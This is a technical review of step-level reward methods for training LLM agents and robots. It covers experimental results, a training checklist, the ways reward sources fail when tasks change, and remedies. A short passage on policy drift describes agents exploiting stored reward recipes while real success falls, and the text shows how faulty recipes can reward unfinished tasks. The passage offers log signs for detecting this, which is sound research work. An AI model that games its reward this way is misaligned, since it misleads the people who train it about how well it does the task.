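Step-level rewards clearly improved agents in several recent experiments. Shang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on three applications from OSWorld. Its success rate, averaged over three runs, was 22.6% before training, 30.4% with outcome rewards, and 34.5% with their step scores added. Wan and colleagues raised success on presentation software from 33.6% to 38.8% by adding the mean step score. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the agent's attention (the internal weights that link what it writes to what it has read) to estimate which earlier steps the final response relied on. It rewards or penalises those steps according to whether the last step did better than a running average. In ScienceWorld, the method outperformed its baseline at every checkpoint, with 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment.

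Differences in computation explain part of the contrast with Singh and colleagues. Most of the agent methods in earlier sections reuse attempts that GRPO already samples, and add little computation. The amount that judges add is harder to predict. Shang and colleagues use a 27-billion-parameter critic to score a 7-billion-parameter agent, and they report success rates without adjusting for the critic's computation.

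Task length probably explains more. Singh and colleagues' models wrote solutions of at most 768 tokens, and at most 380 in most of the experiments. ALFWorld attempts are far longer and contain many separate decisions, so it is much harder to tell from a single score which decisions mattered. This remains a guess, because no study has yet applied Singh and colleagues' accounting to agents.

The contrast with the dark room depends on what the score rewards. Wang concludes that how the signal reaches the agent matters more than what it contains. That is true of the prediction signal, but the DM-PRM experiments suggest it isn't true in general. The judge's scores and the simple rule's scores went into the same formula, which also divides by a standard deviation within the group, yet the judge helped the agent and the rule harmed it. Many of the early groups contained no success, so the judge's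 scores had their full effect in the same situation that made Wang's agents fail.

Shang and colleagues ran a smaller comparison of the same kind. Success was 30.4% with outcome rewards, 31.4% when they put SeekJudge's step scores into their own formula, and 34.5% with their own scores. The percentages imply about 140 tasks, so SeekJudge's scores led to about one more success than outcome rewards, and their own scores led to about six more.

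None of this rules out the possibility that meaningless step scores would also have improved the results. Adding a second advantage term makes the updates larger and produces updates from groups that plain GRPO would ignore, and either change might help by itself. The 5.2-point gain that Wan and colleagues report is also uncertain. They found a standard deviation of about 2 points between repeated runs, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the gain is less than twice that.

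### A checklist before and during training

1. Score a few hundred recorded attempts. Plot the average score by step number and by kind of action. A score that rises with time whatever the outcome will reward long attempts, and DM-PRM's check of the actions that complete a task takes one iteration.
2. Train a baseline that differs only in the step reward. It needs the same normalisation, the same treatment of groups without a success, and its own tuned learning rate. If the new method subtracts only the mean, the baseline should too.
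3. Train with a placebo. Shuffling the step scores within each attempt keeps their average and spread but breaks the link between a score and its step. If the agent improves as much with shuffled scores, the gain comes from something else in the update.
4. Compare the methods at equal cost as well as after equal numbers of updates. Count generated tokens, GPU-hours, calls to a judge and steps in the environment, since the slowest of these differs between a text game and a robot.
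5. Repeat every important run with several random seeds. Wang's healthy runs with the 4-billion-parameter model differed by 4 to 17 points between seeds. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 4, so a gain of 4 points could easily be chance.
6. Track task success on held-out tasks separately from the step reward, along with attempt length and the share of groups without a success. Save checkpoints often. If the step reward rises while success falls, stop and go back to a checkpoint from before the decline, because correcting the reward afterwards may not bring the agent back.

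## How the methods fail when tasks vary

Most experiments with step rewards test agents on the same kind of task that produced the reward signal. The signal might come, for example, from an agent that learned to bookmark WikiHow articles. In use, an agent meets tasks that can differ from the original ones in several ways.

- *A new goal.* The agent now has to rate an article, and has never succeeded at that.
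- *Several routes.* An icon on the page and an entry in a menu both bookmark the article.
- *A new surface.* The button has moved, or the instruction says "save" instead of "bookmark".
- *A new domain or tool set.* The agent moves to a banking app.
- *Policy drift.* The task stays the same, but training changes the agent until it acts in ways that the original attempts never showed.

Each of the five sources of step rewards has its own weaknesses, and each failure leaves signs that a team can look for in its logs. Policy drift can affect all five.

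| Source | What breaks it | Mechanism | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared steps | New goals, several routes | The recipe lacks the deciding step or contains a habit | Failed attempts reach a progress of 1 |
| Comparing states | Surfaces that change on every visit | No states match, or a loose match merges different ones | Most states occur once, or the same action in the "same" state has opposite results |
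| Implicit rewards | New domains | The probability ratio reflects unfamiliar wording | Scores differ between tasks but not between successes and failures at one task |
| General judge | New tools and domains | The question or the judge's assumptions do not fit the local rules | One kind of action scores low even in successful attempts |
| Video progress | New surfaces, new goals | The model scores familiar images instead of the state of the objects | The gap between successes and failures shrinks |

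The usual benchmarks test little of this. ALFWorld's "unseen" tasks take place in new rooms but belong to the same six types as the training tasks. The step reward isn't tested in the new rooms. MileGPO and DM-PRM scored steps only during training, so their good results in those rooms show that the trained agents could cope with a new layout. Some papers don't test agents in new rooms at all. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, validates its ALFWorld agents on 128 attempts at tasks like those in training.

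### One recipe for two goals

A recipe requires at least one success, so a team without one might borrow successes from a related goal. Suppose an agent has bookmarked an article twice and given the same article a thumbs-up twice.

| Goal | Successful attempt |
|---|---|
| Bookmark | search, open, bookmark |
| Bookmark | search, open, scroll, bookmark |
| Rate | search, open, scroll, thumb-up |
| Rate | search, scroll, open, scroll, thumb-up |

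The longest sequence that all four share is "search, open". The labelling rule in *ProgRM* therefore gives the search a progress label of 1/2 and opening the article a label of 1, so progress is complete before the agent takes the only step that distinguishes the two goals. Bookmarking, thumb-up and thumb-down then all get zero step reward, so an agent that opens the article and stops gets as much step reward as one that finishes the task.

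*ProgRM* avoids this mistake by mining each task separately. Its similarity threshold would not have prevented it, because every pair of attempts in the table has a similarity of at least 2/3, above the threshold of 0.6, and all four would land in one group. The grouping could be even less useful with different articles, since search phrases on different topics match only partly and clicks on different articles don't match at all. Two bookmarking attempts could then end up in separate groups, while bookmarking and rating the same article stayed together.

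When a goal has no successes, *ProgRM* relies on its trained progress model. The benchmark's 427 training tasks provide many examples of how the instruction determines the last step, but the model still sometimes confused a thumbs-down with a thumbs-up.

A faulty recipe of this kind is easy to detect before training. It is shorter than the shortest successful attempt, the final action of every successful attempt receives no reward, and many failed attempts match all of it.

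### One recipe per route

Splitting the successes into smaller groups causes the opposite problem. Suppose the agent has bookmarked an article four times, twice by each route:

- Icon, both times: search, scroll, open, press the icon
- Menu, both times: search, open, scroll, open the menu, choose "bookmark"

The two routes have a similarity of 2/4, so *ProgRM* would give each its own recipe. Both recipes now end with the right action, but both also contain a useless scroll, because two attempts are too few to show that it was accidental. In the icon recipe, scrolling adds 0.25 to progress, as much as pressing the icon. An attempt that searches, scrolls through the results and gives up matches half of that recipe, so its progress is 0.5. The correct recipe, "search, open, press the icon", would have given it 1/3.

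Pooling more successes removes accidents, but it also removes required actions that agents can carry out in more than one way. Suppose a useless step appears in 30% of successes, a required action has two equally common forms, and the attempts are independent. The chance that each survives in the recipe is then:

| Successes per recipe | Useless step survives | Required action survives |
|---|---|---|
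| 2 | 9% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 0.8% |

Both columns shrink because the algorithm deletes whatever the attempts do differently, whether or not it matters. The solution is to collect more successes per route. If four successes all use the icon, the icon stays in the recipe and the useless scroll has only a 0.8% chance of staying. But on a hard task, a group of eight attempts rarely contains four successes by one route, so the program has to store successes from earlier in training, when the agent behaved differently.

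If a team has to choose, a recipe that is too specific is probably safer than one that is too general, which gives an unfinished task a progress of 1. The specific recipe rewards some useless steps, but a failed attempt can't reach 1 without the deciding step. It also doesn't penalize a more efficient success much, because *ProgRM*'s labels depend on position. An agent that skips the scroll still reaches 1 when it presses the icon.

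### When no state occurs twice

Methods that compare attempts state by state need a rule for deciding when two states are the same, and the right rule differs by environment. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* uses the text of the current page for WebShop. In ALFWorld, it adds the agent's location, what the agent is holding, a record of what has happened to the objects, and a sorted list of the available commands. Without these additions, an agent holding the right pot and one with empty hands could see the same text. Sorting keeps identical states from looking different when the simulator lists the commands in another order.

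On a real website, the page may contain the time, a new advertisement or a changed recommendation. GiGPO's exact matching then finds no repeated states, and the method reduces to GRPO. The only sign in the logs is a drop in the share of steps whose state also occurs elsewhere in the group, from about three quarters in ALFWorld and WebShop to almost nothing.

Matching states by similarity, the obvious response, can miss the one difference that determines success. Suppose eight attempts reach the checkout page for the right jacket, four with size M and four with size L. The pages differ by one letter, but only the size M attempts succeed.

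| Step | Credit with separate checkout states | Credit with one merged state |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses M | +1 | 0 |
| Chooses L | −1 | 0 |
| Confirms the purchase of M | 0 | +1 |
| Confirms the purchase of L | 0 | −1 |

These are the standardised credits, ignoring the discount, of a graph method such as GraphHCA, which scores an action by the chance of success in the state it leads to. After merging, both choices lead to a state with a 50% chance of success, so neither gets credit. The credit moves to the confirmation, where the same action now appears to succeed half the time for no visible reason. GiGPO uses each attempt's own return, so it would still credit the choice of size correctly but would make the same mistake at the confirmation.

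Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested how much information about the outcome remains after this kind of merging. They turned each action and the response to it into a vector with a fixed text encoder, then used a clustering algorithm to group similar steps within the same task. A simple classifier predicted success from the clusters that an attempt visited. On customer-service and function-calling tasks, the best version for each model reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.95. This is encouraging for coarse matching, but the classifier learned from about 33 labelled attempts per task, four times as many as a GRPO group usually contains. It also predicted only the result of the whole attempt. In the checkout example, a program could predict the result perfectly from the confirmation message and still misidentify the step responsible.

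### The same robot task in a changed scene

Robot researchers have run more direct tests, in which a reward built in one scene scores attempts in another. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, designed a reward for this purpose. They call it FLORA, and it has no connection with the general-purpose model Flora that leads the RoboValue benchmark. It learns from five demonstrations of a task. A program finds the gripper and the relevant objects in the first image, follows points on them in three dimensions, and expresses the points' positions relative to the objects. A language model writes code that converts these positions into a potential, and a numerical search tunes the thresholds in the code. The reward is the change in that potential, plus the change in a second potential that records the highest milestone reached. (The second potential is meant to preserve credit when the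 robot drops an object at the last moment. The proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged treats the task as endless. If attempts end and the final potential is zero, as the theorem requires, the last step takes this credit back.)

For eight simulated tasks, the team collected ten successes, ten partial successes and ten random attempts in each kind of scene. The table shows how well each reward's ranking of the attempts agreed with the simulator's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. VLC is another video-based reward trained on the same demonstrations.

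| Scene | FLORA | ReWiND | LIV, fine-tuned | VLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Object and gripper moved by 40 cm | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Camera turned by 30° | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Objects with new colours and sizes | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

FLORA scored highest in every scene, but its score also fell the most when scenes changed. With altered objects, its lead over ReWiND shrank from 0.27 to 0.08. The size of the reward gap between successful and failed attempts explains more of what happened in training. In the changed scenes, ReWiND's average gap fell from 0.16 to 0.03 or 0.04, which leaves a robot very little to learn from. FLORA's fell from 0.80 to between 0.32 and 0.46.

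The team reused each reward to train a real robot arm to open a box, for 30 minutes in each of five changed scenes. With FLORA, the robot succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 tests in every scene. With ReWiND, it succeeded in 10 after a small shift of the box, in 2 after a large change of camera angle, and in none in the other three scenes. Training with ReWiND was also slower in the original scene, where the robot succeeded in 8 of 20 tests after 20 minutes and all 20 after 40, so the short training time accounts for some of the failures.

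Xu and colleagues also replaced FLORA's code with a neural network that received the same inputs. In successful attempts, the network's scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time than the code's did (0.99 against 0.97 in the original scene, and 0.96 against 0.85 after the objects moved). But the network was worse at ranking successes and failures (0.60 against 0.80 in the original scene), so a team that tested its progress model only on successful videos would have chosen the wrong model.

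All these tests keep the task and change its appearance. *RoboScape-R* (2025) changes the object the robot must put on a plate from a green pepper to garlic. Rewards based on rules applied to the simulator's state kept working, as did rewards from a world model, which predicts what the robot will see. Rewards based on image similarity did worse, and a reward model trained on the original scene did worst. This comparison is based on the reward curve for one successful attempt.

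Of the robots trained on the pepper, only the one that had learned from the world model's reward could place the garlic. The robot trained with the rule-based reward failed, even though that reward still scored the garlic task correctly. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar failure in a language agent. Training a 7-billion-parameter model in BabyAI lowered its WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25 because the model no longer used the valid actions correctly. An agent's failure in a new environment is therefore weak evidence about the reward that trained it, so a team has to test the reward separately.

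### From opening a drawer to closing it

Learned rewards generalize less well to new goals than to new scenes. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on top of fixed image and text encoders. The network takes two camera images and an instruction, and learns from the simulator's rewards which of two states is better. Training covered 24 tasks, including opening a drawer but not closing one.

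Rephrasing the instruction lowered the share of correctly ordered pairs by only 0.002. When the task changed to closing the drawer, that share fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. Kendall's τ, which compares the order of states within an attempt and is 1 for a perfect match, fell from 0.82 to 0.47. On expert attempts alone, it fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72. The model had already been given instructions to close doors and windows, but not drawers.

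Krack and colleagues attribute the drop to the test. The simulator's reward for closing a drawer is nearly always zero until the drawer is shut, so random attempts have almost no true order for the model's graded scores to reproduce. This explains the fall in τ better than the fall in pairwise accuracy, which they define to exclude pairs with nearly equal rewards. The model seems to recognise some progress in a competent attempt at the new task, but it needs further checks before anyone trains a robot on it.

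One of their examples also shows an advantage over learning from demonstrations. The expert moves the arm away from the drawer before closing it. The model's score fell during this detour and peaked when the drawer closed. A model trained on the order of frames in the expert's videos would have rewarded the detour, just as a recipe rewards a scroll that appears in every successful run.

### Trained reward models with new tools

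The examples in ToolPRMBench can be used to measure how a trained process reward model performs on new tools. Li and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-4B on parts of two of the benchmark's four tool sets. They trained the first to name the better of two actions, the second to write out another model's reasoning before naming the better action, and the third using GRPO, with a reward for each correct choice. The table shows the average published accuracy for the two tool sets used in training and for the two new ones.

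| Version | Familiar tool sets | New tool sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.0% | 64.9% |
| Learned the answer | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| Learned the reasoning and the answer | 70.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned by GRPO | 78.2% | 79.0% |

Li and colleagues report that, on new tools, the two versions trained to imitate labels did worse than the model they started from, by 20.4% and 13.6% in relative terms, while the GRPO version did 21.8% better. All three learned from the same examples, so the difference came from the training method, presumably because imitation rewarded patterns specific to the familiar sets. One trained model per method is too few to be confident that GRPO generally transfers this well.

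A case from the function-calling dataset BFCL shows why tools cause such trouble. An agent has to copy files into a folder, and one candidate action passes full file paths to the copy command. This works on an ordinary computer, but the command in this environment accepts only files in the current folder, so the agent must change folders first. A judge that relies on how copying usually works would reward the wrong step every time.

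Two other errors appear in data analysis. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) used several existing PRMs to select among an agent's answers to 450 data-analysis questions. The table includes their 4-billion-parameter model, DataPRM.

| Method of choosing | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | 29.6% | 26.9% | 24.0% |
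| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| GenPRM, 32 billion | 32.7% | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| DataPRM, 4 billion | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

The smaller mathematics model got worse as it had more answers to choose from, a sign that it scored certain wrong answers too highly. Qiu and colleagues found that existing PRMs gave low scores to useful exploration. An agent that guesses a column name may get an error message and learn the right name, but the PRMs scored the error as if it were fatal. They also gave high scores to code that ran without an error message but produced the wrong result, such as a map that lacked the zone it was supposed to show. These faults appear as low scores for steps in successful attempts and high scores throughout failed ones.

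DataPRM can run code to check a step, and it gives a score of 0.5 to a mistake that the agent can still correct. Most of its improvement over the mathematics models comes from domain training. A version with neither environment access nor the 0.5 score still reached 38.9% with 16 answers. Language models labelled its roughly 7,000 training examples with help from human experts, so the method is not label-free.

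Smaller changes in the task reduce performance less. *MASPRM* (2025) scores the intermediate steps of several cooperating language models. In all four combinations tested, training it on one set of questions and testing it on a related set kept 54% to 59% of the improvement from training on the second set. For example, accuracy on MATH was 42.5% without a reward model, 47.9% with one trained on easier mathematics problems and 51.8% with one trained on MATH. But these tasks share a format, and none involves an environment with its own rules.

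A change in the order in which tools depend on each other may be the hardest case for anything that learned from sequences. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulated set of tools and then reversed a dependency, so that the agent needed the output of tool B before it could call tool A. Accuracy dropped sharply, both for agents that had imitated demonstrations and for agents trained with GRPO, because they often kept to the old order even though the documentation stated the new one. The experiment didn't test reward models, but a recipe has the same weakness by construction, because an attempt that correctly calls B and then A can match only one step of the recipe "A, B".

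### New tasks, new models and new benchmarks compared

*Divergent Paths* separates three of these changes within one experiment. Its model, Precog-RM, uses the same text vectors as the clustering test and learns to place successful attempts at a task near each other and away from failed ones. For a new task, it needs a few attempts with known outcomes but no further training. It averages the successes and the failures separately, then predicts the outcome of another attempt from that attempt's distance to each average.

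Precog-RM still worked well on new tasks from a familiar benchmark. With four successes and four failures as examples, its AUROC was 0.92 on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, 0.88 on BFCL and 0.78 on AgentClinic, a set of simulated medical consultations. It did somewhat worse on attempts by an unfamiliar model. Its average AUROC was 0.795 when it had learned from one other model's attempts and 0.835 when it had learned from two, compared with about 0.86 for familiar models.

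A new benchmark removed the benefit of training altogether.

| Training data | τ²-bench | BFCL | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| One other benchmark | 0.763–0.796 | 0.745–0.777 | 0.617–0.619 |
| Both other benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

An untrained network did better than one trained on the wrong domain. The untrained network works at all because the text vectors already carry information and the examples come from the new task. Training on another domain apparently discards some of that information. Precog-RM predicts outcomes and does not score steps. The change in its prediction from one step to the next could serve as a step reward, as in RUDDER, but Gill and colleagues did not try this.

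### A policy that keeps changing

If one model's attempts help to predict the outcomes of another's, ordinary policy drift should be manageable. Gill and colleagues tested this during GRPO training on τ²-bench. Precog-RM stopped each attempt once it could predict the outcome with confidence, and the agent received that prediction as its reward. In one version, the examples came only from the current run, mostly from the three latest batches for each task. In another, the initial examples were attempts by a different, much larger model.

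| Examples | Confidence needed to stop | Compute saved | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | – | – | 35.0% |
| Current run, a quarter of attempts always finished | 0.8 | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Current run | 0.7 | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Started with another model's attempts | 0.8 | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Started with another model's attempts | 0.7 | 63.0% | 28.3% |

The untrained agent succeeded 20.8% of the time, so training kept most of its benefit even with examples from another model and a threshold of 0.8. Standard deviations over three runs are around 2 to 6 points, and only the last row is clearly worse than ordinary GRPO.

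Drift is more dangerous when the agent changes to collect the reward. The logs can help distinguish this from other drift. If success rises while attempts match the stored recipes less well, the agent has probably found a better route, and the recipes need updating. If the match improves while success falls, the agent is exploiting the recipes, and adding its latest attempts without checking their outcomes would make the problem worse.

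### Remedies

The simplest way to handle new surface details is to describe steps in general terms and fill in the details from the task. The recipe "search for *topic*, open *topic*, bookmark *topic*" applies to any article, so a program could pool bookmarking attempts across articles while keeping them separate from rating attempts. The details must include the direction of a rating, or a thumbs-down will match a thumbs-up. FLORA applies the same idea to robots by using positions relative to objects. Without relative positions, agreement with the simulator's ranking fell from 0.57 to 0.47 when the objects moved, but hardly changed in the original scene. For language agents, TRCA's rules work this way and gave good results on familiar types of task, but no one has yet tested recipes with fill-in details on new tasks.

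Conditional rules can handle tasks with several routes or changed dependencies. "The article is bookmarked" applies whether the agent used the icon or the menu, and "call A once B has returned a result" remains correct if the program takes the dependency from the current documentation. FLORA ranked attempts better than the neural network did, which is evidence for writing conditions as code. The rule-based reward in *RoboScape-R* also still worked when the object changed, but it could read the simulator's state, which a camera or screenshot doesn't provide. Someone must also check the rules for each environment.

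Retrieving the recipe of a similar task has the weakest support. *ProgRM* already selects the best-matching recipe within a task, but it sets no minimum for how well the recipe must match. Retrieval across tasks would need one, and similar wording is a poor guide, since "give the article a thumb-up" and "give the article a thumb-down" differ by one word but require opposite actions. The results for Precog-RM across benchmarks suggest that experience from the wrong domain can be worse than none.

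A few examples from the new task help most reliably. With one success and one failure, Precog-RM reached an AUROC of 0.87 on τ²-bench, 0.84 on BFCL and 0.71 on AgentClinic. These scores were 0.06 to 0.12 higher than those of the best other method fitted to the same two attempts. With eight of each, Precog-RM reached 0.93, 0.89 and 0.81. For FLORA, going from three demonstrations to five raised the ranking score in moved scenes from 0.42 to 0.57, but ten gave only 0.58. When people labelled the subtasks in the five demonstrations, the score rose to 0.68, so better labels helped more than five extra demonstrations. Artificial examples are less dependable. Li and colleagues created training data for the two new tool sets by inserting wrong actions into correct attempts, which improved accuracy by over 22% on one set and made almost no difference on the other.

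None of this helps with a goal that the agent has never achieved, because the examples must include a success. The program can then fall back on the outcome reward. SCPO and GiGPO do so automatically, since their step credit is zero when nothing matches. A trained model has to detect when its predictions are unreliable, which is harder. At a threshold of 0.8, Precog-RM stopped only 25% of attempts on AgentClinic, compared with 69% and 56% on the other two benchmarks, so it abstained more often where it was less reliable. But its predictions for the attempts it stopped on AgentClinic were still close to chance.

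The agent learns nothing from the fallback when every attempt fails, as usually happens with a new and difficult goal. A general judge like the one Fan and colleagues use can still score those attempts, but a person would have to complete the task once, or check some of the judge's scores by hand, before the agent trains on those scores.
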